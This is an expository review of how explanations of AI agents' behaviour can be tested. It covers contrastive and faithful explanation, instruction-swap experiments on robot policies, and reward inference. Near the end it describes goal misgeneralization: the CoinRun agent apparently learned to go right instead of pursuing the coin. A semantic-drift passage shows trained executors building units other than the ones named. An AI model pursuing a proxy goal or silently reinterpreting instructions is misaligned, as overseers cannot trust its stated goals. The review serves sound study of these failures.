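# Natural-language explanations of what goal-directed agents do, and what they show about causes

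## Goals, policies and the questions an explanation can answer

An artificial agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and repeats this over many steps. People usually give it a goal, often in ordinary words such as "bring the red key" or "book a table for two". Natural-language explanations of agents are sentences meant to tell a reader why the agent did what it did. Some restate the instruction. Others come from a person who watches the agent, a second AI model that reads a record of its actions, text the agent writes before acting, or methods that turn the numbers inside its neural network into words. The field that studies these explanations is called explainable AI, or explainable reinforcement learning when the agent learned its behaviour from rewards.

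Any of these sources could produce the same sentence, "It turned left to fetch the key." Whether it explains anything depends on what the reader wanted to know and whether it is true of this particular agent.

### Agents, policies and values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, describes behaviour as a loop. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the environment's current state s, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the step a number. A policy, written π, maps what the agent observes to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. In current systems the policy is usually a trained neural network, so people can't read its rule directly.

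A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a|s,g), takes the goal as an additional input and gives the probability of action a in state s under goal g. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) splits the goal into a compact representation and a function that measures progress towards the goal. For "fetch the key", the representation could be an encoding of the sentence, and the function could return 1 when the robot picks up the key and 0 otherwise. The function defines success, and the policy has to determine how to achieve it.

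Many agents also estimate how good each action is. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes that action in a given state and then follows its policy:

Q(s,a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ for the one after, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a user tells a robot to fetch a key, and the robot turns left at a junction. Let γ be 0.9. If the left corridor gets the robot to the key on its sixth action, counting the turn, the Q-value of turning left is 0.9⁵, about 0.59. If the right corridor takes eight actions, the Q-value of turning right is 0.9⁷, about 0.48, so an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value goes left. If both corridors take six actions, both turns have a Q-value of about 0.59, and the Q-values don't determine which way the agent turns.

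### One left turn, four questions

Someone who asks "why did it turn left?" might want any of these:

- What was the turn for? To fetch the key.
- Why left rather than right? Perhaps the left corridor is two steps shorter.
- Which features of the environment mattered? Perhaps the position of the key, or perhaps a lamp that happened to be on in the left corridor.
- What process produced the turn? Perhaps the network compared two routes. Perhaps it learned to turn left at junctions and compared nothing.

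When both corridors lead to the key, "to fetch the key" explains what the agent's left turn was for, but not why it went left rather than right, since a right turn would also have led to the key.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) claims that people who ask why are asking "why P rather than Q?" Q, the foil, is something that did not happen, and it is often left unstated. An answer to such a question is a contrastive explanation. For example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the alternative was leaving it closed. It is a bad answer if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

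The stated goal is sometimes a good contrastive explanation, but it fails when the foil would also have achieved the goal. If the user wondered why the robot went left instead of back to its charger, "to fetch the key" is enough, since the key isn't at the charger. If the right-hand corridor has a locked door, the goal and that fact together also explain why the robot went left rather than right.

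Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every why-question has a foil. In their view, people also ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity, wanting the whole causal chain, and turn to contrasts when something surprises them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are inevitably contrastive and thinks older theories could account for them even if they were. Little in this section depends on whether every why-question has a foil, because a person puzzled by a left turn normally has another turn in mind.

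In practice, the same goal often fits several different actions. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes an autonomous car that brakes to a halt when another vehicle suddenly merges from the left. The car could also have slowed smoothly, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield. The goal of reaching the destination fits all three actions. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, give a similar example on a grid where an agent cannot go backwards. Several routes to a known goal are equally good, so an observer would find any of them reasonable, but only one leaves a single possible continuation after the first move. An observer who knows the goal may therefore find the agent's route reasonable afterwards without having been able to predict it.

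The agent's own values may not supply the missing reason, as Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) show in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. In their example, an agent has two possible first moves, and each leads to a final reward of 2 if the agent then chooses well. Both moves have a Q-value of 2, so nobody can tell from that number which path the agent expects to follow. Yau and colleagues conclude that a post hoc explanation, one produced after the action by something other than the process that chose it, cannot in general recover the intended path from Q-values; the training process has to record the information as it goes. An experimenter who can run the policy will see which way the agent goes, but seeing it go left doesn't explain why it went left. If the moves are truly tied, there may be no reason beyond the rule that breaks ties.

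### Why people explain by goals

People attribute goals even to things much simpler than robots. Miller recounts a 1944 study in which Heider and Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities.

The psychologist Bertram Malle has described this habit in the most detail. In *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005), he says that people consider an action intentional when the agent wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended the action, had the skill to do it, and was aware of doing it. In about 80% of cases, they then explain the action by the agent's reasons, which are desires for an outcome and beliefs about how to reach it. Speakers rarely give all of these reasons, because listeners can infer the rest. For example, listeners who are told that a woman rushed off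 because she thought she was late will infer that she wanted to be on time.

Such brevity is risky with a robot. Someone who hears "to fetch the key" assumes that the robot had detected the key and judged that going left would lead to it. This assumption is usually safe with a human colleague, but with a neural network it is a guess about the policy, and nothing in the explanation shows that anyone has checked it.

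Malle also describes explanations that cite the background to someone's reasons, such as "Anne invited Ben for dinner because she is friendly". Anne need not have thought about her friendliness. For the robot, "most of its training mazes had the key on the left" would be a background explanation, and an engineer might well learn more from it than from the goal.

Goal explanations are good for prediction because a goal is a cause that keeps operating when circumstances change. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver who intends to go home and will take another road if the usual one is closed. In Miller's version, Romeo climbs or knocks down a wall to reach Juliet, while iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop at the wall. A user who knows that the robot is after the key can expect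 it to reach the key, whatever turns it takes, and for many users that is most of what matters. This assumes that the goal actually steers the robot, since a robot that always turns left will do so even when that leads to a dead end.

Gyevnar and colleagues also tested which explanations people prefer. They asked 54 people to explain the behaviour of a blue car in short traffic animations, and 382 others to rate the explanations. Those written in answer to a question about the car's purpose scored significantly better than those describing how the scene would have to change for the car to act differently. The best predictor of an explanation's rated quality was how strongly it seemed to concern the car's goals. People referred to mental states as readily for a self-driving car as for a human driver.

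The purpose question, though, was why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal", so it invited a contrast as well as a purpose. An explanation that only appealed to instructions could also get a low rating. For a scene in which the car stops at a crossing, raters gave 4.8 out of 5 to an explanation that cited traffic law and pedestrian safety, and 2.06 to "It just followed the directions". These are single examples, so they prove little. The larger limit is that the cars were animations, so the ratings measure how satisfying people found an explanation and could not have measured whether it was true of a driving policy.

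### Three things a causal claim can be about

"The robot turned left because the key was there" sounds like one causal claim. It could be any of three.

An explanation of why a robot turned left could mean that turning left brings the robot to the key, which is a claim about the world. That claim depends on the corridors and the key's location, and would be just as true if somebody had pushed the robot round the corner. The explanation could also mean that the robot would have turned right if the key had been on the right, which is a claim about the policy's inputs. Or it could mean that some part of the network represents where the key is and later parts use that to select the turn, which is a claim about the policy's internal steps.

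Yau and colleagues' method concerns the future states an agent expects from an action. They contrast it with work on which parts of the environment drive the action, and they say they are not trying to understand the agent's internal computations.

Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the next. A robot that turns left at every junction will reach a key on the left, so the claim about the world is true but the claim about the inputs is false. Two robots could also respond identically to every possible arrangement of key and corridors, one by searching a map and the other by looking up the answer in an enormous table. Their internal steps would have almost nothing in common, but no test of their inputs and outputs would tell them apart.

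### Intervention

In an intervention, the experimenter sets one thing (an instruction, an object, a sentence, an activation) to a chosen value and observes what changes. An activation is the list of numbers a neural network computes at one layer for a given input. On the interventionist account of causation, which Miller summarises, the causes of an effect are the things one can change to change the effect.

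To see why watching is no substitute, suppose someone has logs of a hundred runs. In every run the key lay in the left corridor, a lamp was on in the left corridor, and the robot turned left. At least four rules fit these logs perfectly. They come apart only when somebody moves the key or the lamp:

| Rule the policy might follow | Both left (the logs) | Key moved right | Lamp moved right | Both moved right |
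|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go towards the key | left | right | left | right |
| Go towards the lamp | left | left | right | right |
| Always go left | left | left | left | left |
| Go left if either is on the left, otherwise right | left | left | left | right |

Another thousand runs of the same sort would add nothing. More varied logs would help somewhat, since the key and the lamp might sometimes end up on different sides by chance. But whoever arranged those runs may have changed something else whenever the key moved, and nobody can rule that out from the logs alone. An experimenter can rule it out by moving the key and holding everything else fixed. This is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter can restore the exact state at the junction, move the key and run the policy again.

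A single intervention can still mislead. Under the rule in the last row, moving only the key leaves the robot turning left because the lamp is enough to make it turn, so a hasty experimenter would wrongly conclude that the key does not matter. Halpern and Pearl's formal definition of causation, as Miller presents it, allows for this by letting a cause be a set of events. Different values for the members of the set would have prevented the outcome, and the set must contain nothing superfluous. Here the set is the key and the lamp together.

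Each of the three causal claims needs its own intervention. Researchers can test what a turn causes by sending the robot down each corridor, which inputs matter by changing the instruction or the objects, and the internal steps by overwriting activations while the network runs.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true of the agent, and faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the action. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

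Text explanations are especially likely to sound plausible without reflecting how the model works. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns to produce what people would write, and nothing in that training ties its sentences to the model it is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg also refuse to assume that any system is transparent without evidence, and the same standard applies to the reasoning text an agent writes before it acts.

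They rule out human judgements of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model and would not need one. They also rule out measuring whether explanations improve users' performance. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection to how the model decides.

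Gyevnar and colleagues object to judging explanations by fidelity alone, because people differ in what they understand and need. Miller goes further and suggests that when the aim is trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. That view is defensible, at least when the stakes are low, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the agent will behave in a new building, because a convincing but false explanation of its policy will give wrong predictions there.

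Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, "It turned left because the key was there" is equally plausible under all four rules in the table. As a claim about what the robot's policy responds to, it is faithful if the robot goes towards the key, and false if it goes towards the lamp or always goes left. If either cue is enough, the explanation is correct for runs in which the lamp is on the right, but incomplete for runs in which both are on the left.

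## Whether the stated goal drives the behaviour

"It turned left because the user asked for the key" is a claim about the effect of an instruction, which is one of the policy's inputs and about the easiest to change. An experimenter can leave the corridors, the key and the lamp in place, ask for something else, and see whether the robot still turns left. Several groups ran this kind of experiment on robot policies in 2026. Their results give much less support to explanations that cite the stated goal than the robots' success rates would suggest.

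### From sentence to movement

*Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020) describes how reinforcement learning agents usually processed instructions at the time. A recurrent network, which reads words one after another, turns the instruction into a list of numbers called an embedding. The policy then computes an action from the embedding and the agent's current state. This text encoder is trained jointly with the policy or the reward function, so it only has to keep distinctions that helped during training. If "red key" and "blue key" never called for different actions, they can end up having the same effect.

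Most of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Engineers start with a model that already relates pictures to text and train it to imitate demonstrations. The model splits the images and the instruction into tokens, each represented by a list of numbers, and an operation called attention lets the computation for one token draw on others. π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, produces a short series of movements by refining random numbers over several steps. The instruction can affect these movements by two routes. The tokens that become the movements can draw on the instruction directly, or on image tokens that have themselves drawn on the instruction.

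### Changing the instruction and nothing else

The test compares the robot's action probabilities in the same state under two instructions, π(a|s,g) and π(a|s,g′). If the probabilities are the same whatever the second instruction is, the instruction has no effect in that state, and "because the user asked for it" is a false explanation there, however often the robot succeeds. If the probabilities change, the instruction affects them, but it may not have the effect a reader would expect, so the experimenter also has to check where the arm goes.

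What the test shows depends heavily on the choice of the replacement instruction, g′. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that leave the old action correct, such as a paraphrase, from changes that require a new one. A robot that still succeeds after a paraphrase may have understood it, or may have ignored the instruction altogether. Deleting the instruction is more informative, but the policy may not have been trained on blank instructions, so a drop in success could come from the unfamiliar input. The clearest test asks for a different task that is possible in the same scene. The experimenter can then count how often the robot does the new task and how often it still does the old one.

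*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares several such changes in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a robot model from NVIDIA. Both models react strongly to empty instructions and direction words, but comparatively little to abstract rephrasing or the names of absent objects. The last result is odd if the words work by picking out an object in the image, because a policy that searched for the named object would probably behave quite differently when it found nothing.

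### A policy that never saw the words

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from training as well. Their policy learned from images alone. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same architecture trained with instructions.

The image-only result shows that a policy can solve almost as much of this benchmark without the text, because the scene usually reveals the task. It doesn't show that the second policy ignores its instructions. A policy trained with text might identify the task from the picture, the sentence or both, and it could score about the same in each case. This is the same problem as with the key and the lamp, since the instruction and the scene always indicate the same task.

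Lian and colleagues' results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, show that a policy can usually succeed from the image alone when the scene identifies the task. In three of the four suites, each scene goes with one task, and the image-only policy succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials, against 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the policy trained with text. In the fourth suite, Goal, ten tasks share a scene. The image-only policy fell to 9.8%, about what it would get by picking one of the ten at random and doing it well. The policy trained with text reached 97.4%, which would be practically impossible without using the text.

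They also state the point in terms of information. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. H(ℓ|v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after one sees the image, and I(ℓ;a|v) is how much the action and the instruction reveal about each other given that image:

I(ℓ;a|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

With ten equally likely tasks in a scene, H(ℓ|v) is log₂10, about 3.3 bits. With one task it is zero, and the demonstrations contain no evidence that actions depend on the words. Lian and colleagues infer that a model cannot learn such a dependence from them, which seems too strong. The inequality describes the demonstrations, and it means that relying on the text gives a model no advantage in imitating them. Relying on the picture gives no advantage either, and some models trained on such data depend heavily on the instruction.

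One of their own comparisons also suggests that policies trained with text make some use of it. They trained an image-only policy on more varied recordings of real robots, and it fitted those recordings fairly well. But it had almost no success in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different, while the version with text reached a 55.2% success rate.

### Trained policies, changed requests

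In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the more direct test. They took three policies trained with instructions and removed the instruction at test time. The table gives the percentage of LIBERO trials in which each policy succeeded.

| Model | All suites, with instruction | All suites, instruction removed | Goal suite only, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
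| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |

The models score similarly on the ordinary benchmark but differ greatly when the instruction is left blank. OpenVLA-OFT keeps most of its success rate, while π0 loses most of its own. π0 may do worse because it depends on the instruction or because it handles a blank one poorly.

Fang and colleagues therefore also wrote 50 new tasks that were possible in LIBERO's scenes but that the models had rarely or never seen there. When instructed to do these tasks, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and completed the requested task in 13.2%. It completed the scene's old task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of runs and the old one in 78.6%.

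Lack of skill can't fully explain why the robots failed at the new tasks. When the experimenters removed the old target from the scenes in one of the four groups of tasks, average success on the same new instructions doubled, from 20% to 40%. The robots had some of the skill they needed, but the familiar object had been drawing the arm away.

Whether an instruction affects behaviour can also depend on the scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trained a single OpenVLA-OFT policy on two kinds of scene and then swapped its instructions. The policy completed the instructed task in 98% of trials where only the instruction identified the task, and in 0% where the layout of the scene identified it too. So the explanation "it did this because the user asked" was true only in the first kind of scene. In the second kind, the result was less extreme for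 π0.5, which followed the swapped instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%.

Xie and Alanwar also found the reverse. They added a visual tag that identified the task in every training image, but the policy never learned to use it because the instruction already fitted the data. Policies seem to learn whichever cue is sufficient in training, and which cue they learned can't be inferred from their success rate on familiar tasks.

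### The right words, the wrong place

A policy can depend on the instruction and still fail to do what it asks. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks in which an arm picks up a named object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one condition, they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. In the other, they kept the scene but requested a different object in it, using an instruction the model had been trained on in another scene. The table entries are numbers of runs.

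| Model | Runs per condition | Target moved: closes at its old place | Target moved: closes on the target | New request: closes at the place of the scene's usual task | New request: closes where the requested object stood in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 |
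| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the same place whatever the request, and SmolVLA mostly did. The three π models responded to the new request, so they would pass a test of only whether the action changes. But they reached for the spot where the requested object had stood in the demonstrations for that object, which something else now occupied. Under a new request, only π0.5 closed on the requested object, in 2 of 200 runs. If a π model reached for the butter's old spot, "It reached there because the user asked for the butter" would be true, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the robot had located the butter.

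This also complicates Fang and colleagues' figures. These LIBERO tasks put the target in one of only two places, so an arm heading for the requested object's usual place will sometimes reach the scene's old target. Their benchmark would count that as a return to the old task. Some of the apparent scene-following in π0 and π0.5 may therefore be a response to the instruction, with the arm going to where the requested object usually is.

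Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by labelling what π0.5 did in 381 runs with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of runs it performed a familiar task, usually the original one and sometimes another from training. It followed the new requirement at least approximately in 27%, and its movement was incoherent in only 4%. For example, when asked to put a plate on the cabinet, the robot could smoothly place the bowl there instead. An observer inferring the goal from that movement would have concluded that the robot was meant to move the bowl.

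The arm still used vision in these failures. In all nine runs that combined a swap of objects with a small shift in position, it adjusted to the shift but went for the object in the target's old slot. It used the words to select a familiar movement and the camera images to fine-tune it. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports a test that kept a policy's instructions but removed the image or replaced it with another view of the same scene. The policy no longer produced clearly different movements for different directions, so its apparent obedience to the words had depended on also having the usual image.

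Zhang and colleagues traced the conflict inside π0.5 by blocking each of the two routes from instruction to movement. With the target moved, and under a stricter count that left out ambiguous cases, the unaltered model reached it in 29 of 200 runs. This fell to 0 when they stopped the image tokens from reading the instruction, and rose to 64 when they instead stopped the movement tokens from reading it directly. The instruction therefore directed the arm towards the object through the image tokens, but towards the object's old place through the direct route. The original scenes didn't reveal this conflict because the two places coincide there, and blocking the direct route still left 199 successful reaches out of 200.

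π0 makes nearly the same mistake as the other model, but for a different reason. Neither block made it reach for the moved object. Its attention from the object's name to the image doesn't follow the object when it moves, so the model may be unable to find the named object.

### What the proposed remedies achieve

If the scene predicts the task, a policy needs demonstrations of several tasks in one scene, as Lian and colleagues recommend. It needs demonstrations of one instruction in scenes that require different movements if the instruction predicts the movement. Chen and colleagues built pairs of these same-instruction demonstrations and trained on both members of a pair in the same update. In simulation, π0.5's success after objects swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with the same number of demonstrations, success at new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.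 The difference between the paired scenes has to be visible. An early version mirrored some scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in much the same parts of the image, and success under ordinary conditions fell from 94% to 24%.

Existing demonstrations are expensive to replace, so other remedies work with what is there. Fang and colleagues' method computes one movement with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

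a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Setting ω to 1 gives the original policy; the π0.5 experiments used 1.5. With a separately trained image-only policy, π0.5's rate of contact with requested objects rose from 30.8% to 46.3%, and its success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. On a real robot, success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

Strengthening the influence of the words helps only where they steer the arm toward the right place. When Zhang and colleagues applied the version of this method that needs no extra training to scenes with moved targets, π0.5's reaches to a moved can of soup fell from 21 of 50 to 5, and success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. Their own correction amplifies the words' effect that passes through the image and subtracts their direct effect. With it, the arm reached moved objects in 52.6%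 of runs instead of 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8% instead of 16.6%. Success on the original tasks fell only to 95.2%. The correction did not help with the barbecue sauce, where the model's attention already showed little preference for the named object. They chose the correction's settings on starting positions that reappear in the evaluation, so these gains may be slightly overstated.

Lian and colleagues instead change the training objective to reward internal action representations that help predict the instruction beyond what the image already reveals. Success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv. A higher success rate doesn't by itself show that the words now matter more, for the same reasons that the image-only result was ambiguous. Their trial on a real arm with four vegetables is better evidence, because the demonstrations for all four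 came from the same scene. The method succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts in that trial, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy.

### When one part of an agent instructs another

Some agents generate their own instructions. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies latent language policies, which consist of two networks. An instructor picks a message, such as "build a spearman", based on an observation, and an executor chooses actions based on both the message and the observation. The message looks like an ideal explanation because it precedes the action and the executor acts on it. The reasoning that some robots write before they move is appealing for similar reasons.

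The reward doesn't necessarily require agents to use words with their ordinary meanings. Jacob and colleagues show this with a small game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. Both receive a reward if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, regardless of the message.

Let θI be the probability that the instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, and θE the probability that the executor pushes the button the message names. The pair succeeds when both use the words normally or both use them backwards:

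P(success) = θI θE + (1 − θI)(1 − θE)

This equals 1 when both values are 1, and also when both are 0.

Training moves each value in the direction that raises success. The slope for θE is 2θI − 1, and the slope for θI is 2θE − 1. If the executor starts with a fair grasp of the words, at θE = 0.6, and the instructor starts at θI = 0.2, the executor's slope is −0.6 and the instructor's is +0.2. The executor's value falls below one half before the instructor's rises above it, and from then on both slopes are negative. Both values end at 0, where the pair always succeeds but every message means its opposite. Jacob and colleagues call this semantic drift and prove that it happens whenever the two starting values add up to less than 1.

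We can add a second task, in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. It has its own instructor, which also starts at 0.2, but shares the executor. The second task contributes a slope of 1 − 2θI₂ for θE, so the combined slope is 2(θI₁ − θI₂), where θI₁ and θI₂ are the values for the first and second instructors. This slope is zero at the start. Both instructors usually send "push blue" for a triangle, which is backwards for the first task but normal for the second, so their contributions of −0.6 and +0.6 cancel. The executor still leans towards the ordinary meaning, so raising the first instructor's value and lowering the second's both improve performance. As soon as the two values differ in this way, the combined slope becomes positive and θE rises towards 1. The outcome therefore depends on the executor's initial understanding, not on the instructors' starting habits.

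The proof covers only these very simple agents, with instructors that start out alike and an executor that begins above one half. The more general idea is that a private code between one instructor and one executor is hard to maintain when the executor has to serve instructors with different needs.

Jacob and colleagues then tried this in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. Their agents first imitated human instructors and executors, then learned from wins and losses. Training on the standard game raised the win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%, and training on three versions of the rules with a shared executor raised it to 76.5%. During training, some messages drifted from their original meanings. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen won more often, and training reinforced the mistake.

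The researchers measured the drift by sending the executor messages and counting which units it built. The probabilities of building a unit other than the one named, summed across unit types, totalled 2.98 after training on one version of the game and 1.98 after training on three. An executor that always built the named unit would score 0, so training on several versions reduced the drift but did not remove it. When paired with an instructor that had only imitated humans, the executor trained on one version won 48.4% of games, while the one trained on three, which had served several instructors, won 60.7%.

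The instructor in this experiment could choose only among 500 sentences that people had written, so every message remained good English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) kept more of the system fixed in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. In their game, a speaker describes an image so that a listener can pick it out, and one of their methods freezes the network that writes the captions and learns only to choose among its suggestions. They also compare a listener that learns together with the speaker with one that is trained beforehand and then frozen, and they expect less drift with the second. In MiniRTS, the executor, which corresponds to the listener, changed how it understood the messages.

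Changing the message in a drifted agent would change what it builds, so the message passes the intervention test. But a person who reads "build a swordsman" will expect the wrong unit. To use such messages as explanations, someone has to check what each one makes the executor do.

### What a working goal leaves open

Even when an instruction drives the behaviour, the policy finds the right object, and the words keep their ordinary meaning, the instruction usually fits many outcomes. Colas and colleagues counted these outcomes for a simulated arm with three coloured blocks, where a goal is a pattern of which blocks are close to or above which others. The arm can reach 35 such patterns. For a given starting arrangement, an average of 16.7 of them satisfy an instruction such as "put red close to green".

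An ordinary instruction-following policy told to put the red block close to the green one would tend to push red towards green each time. Colas and colleagues' agent first draws at random one of the block patterns that satisfy the instruction, then passes it to a policy that reaches patterns and never receives the instruction itself. It might build a pyramid, or line up blue, green and red. If the first attempt fails, it can draw another pattern, and five attempts raised its success rate from 89% to 99%. A swap test would show that the instruction matters, since a different one gives a different set of patterns. But if a user asks why the agent built a pyramid rather than a line, the instruction doesn't explain the choice, because both would have put red close to green.

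## Inferring an agent's goal from what it does

An observer who doesn't know whether an instruction is driving an agent can ignore the instruction and infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. If a robot goes to the key every time, its goal is presumably to get the key. A family of methods called inverse reinforcement learning automates this inference by searching for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice. There is always more than one such function, and they can describe very different goals.

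### Different rewards, identical behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour at all. Doubling every reward also leaves the best actions as they were. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that comes after s. Suppose a robot at a junction can reach the key in two actions by going left or in three by going right. R is 1 for reaching the key and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. A lamp lights the first stretch of the right corridor. That stretch has a potential of 1, and every other place has a potential of 0.

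| Turn | Rewards under R | Q-value under R | Rewards under R′ | Q-value under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0, 1 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 | 0.9, −1, 1 | 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.81 |

Under R′, the robot gains nothing overall by stepping into the lamplight, although the 0.9 reward for that step looks like a taste for lamps. Stepping out again brings a penalty of 1, which is worth 0.9 at the junction because it comes one step later. If the robot stays in the light forever, each extra step brings a penalty of 0.1, and the discounted penalties also add up to 0.9.

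The same cancellation happens on any route through any maze. Entering a state adds its potential and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so only the potential of the starting state remains, provided the potential is zero wherever the task ends:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Every action from s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Moving the key would therefore not help an observer work out which of the two rewards the robot has. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict a perfect planner, because the robot acts the same way under both rewards.

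The difference between R and R′ matters if the robot plans badly. A robot that looks only at the next reward has no preference at the junction under R, since both turns give a reward of 0 at first, but it goes right under R′. So an observer can't settle on a reward without also deciding how well the robot plans.

### When the agent may be irrational

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove an extreme version of this difficulty, that any reward function is compatible with any policy. They split a policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the result, π = p(R). To prove that any reward function fits, they choose a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the policy in question. Watching for longer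 wouldn't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy.

Applied to the robot that turns left and reaches the key, their argument allows all of these accounts:

- It wants the key and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the key and reliably picks the worst action for doing so.
- It wants nothing and simply has this policy.
- It wants, in each state, to take exactly the action that it takes there.

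Choosing the simplest account does little to favor the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the reward and the planner. By that measure, the second account is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. Any full account has to generate the policy, and the third and fourth need little more than a description of it, so the sensible account can't be much shorter than they are. For a human being, Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible account to be longer, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

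The last step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments, such as that centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple recipe. All the results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could be designed to express the preferred account in a single character. The point about minus signs is much harder to avoid.

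All four accounts predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them matters to anyone who wants to help the robot. An assistant who believed that the robot was trying and failing to avoid the key would hide the key from it. People often agree about each other's goals, even though the same behaviour can fit several. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't have come from observation alone. Any observer who names an agent's goal relies on such assumptions, and a language model asked to name one has its own.

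With artificial agents, there seems to be a shortcut. Somebody wrote down the reward function used in training, so perhaps that is the goal.

### The coin or the right-hand end

The best-known counterexample comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022). It uses CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The trained agent got there competently.

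"It wants the coin" and "it goes right" both fit this behaviour. An observer could weigh them with Bayes' rule, where "coin" and "right" stand for the two explanations:

P(coin | behaviour) / P(right | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | coin) / P(behaviour | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

In the training levels, both explanations predict the same run, so the first fraction on the right-hand side is 1 and the observer's odds don't change, however many levels the agent plays. An observer who knows that the training reward was for coins will start out favouring the explanation that the agent is after the coin. If that is wrong, nothing in training will correct it.

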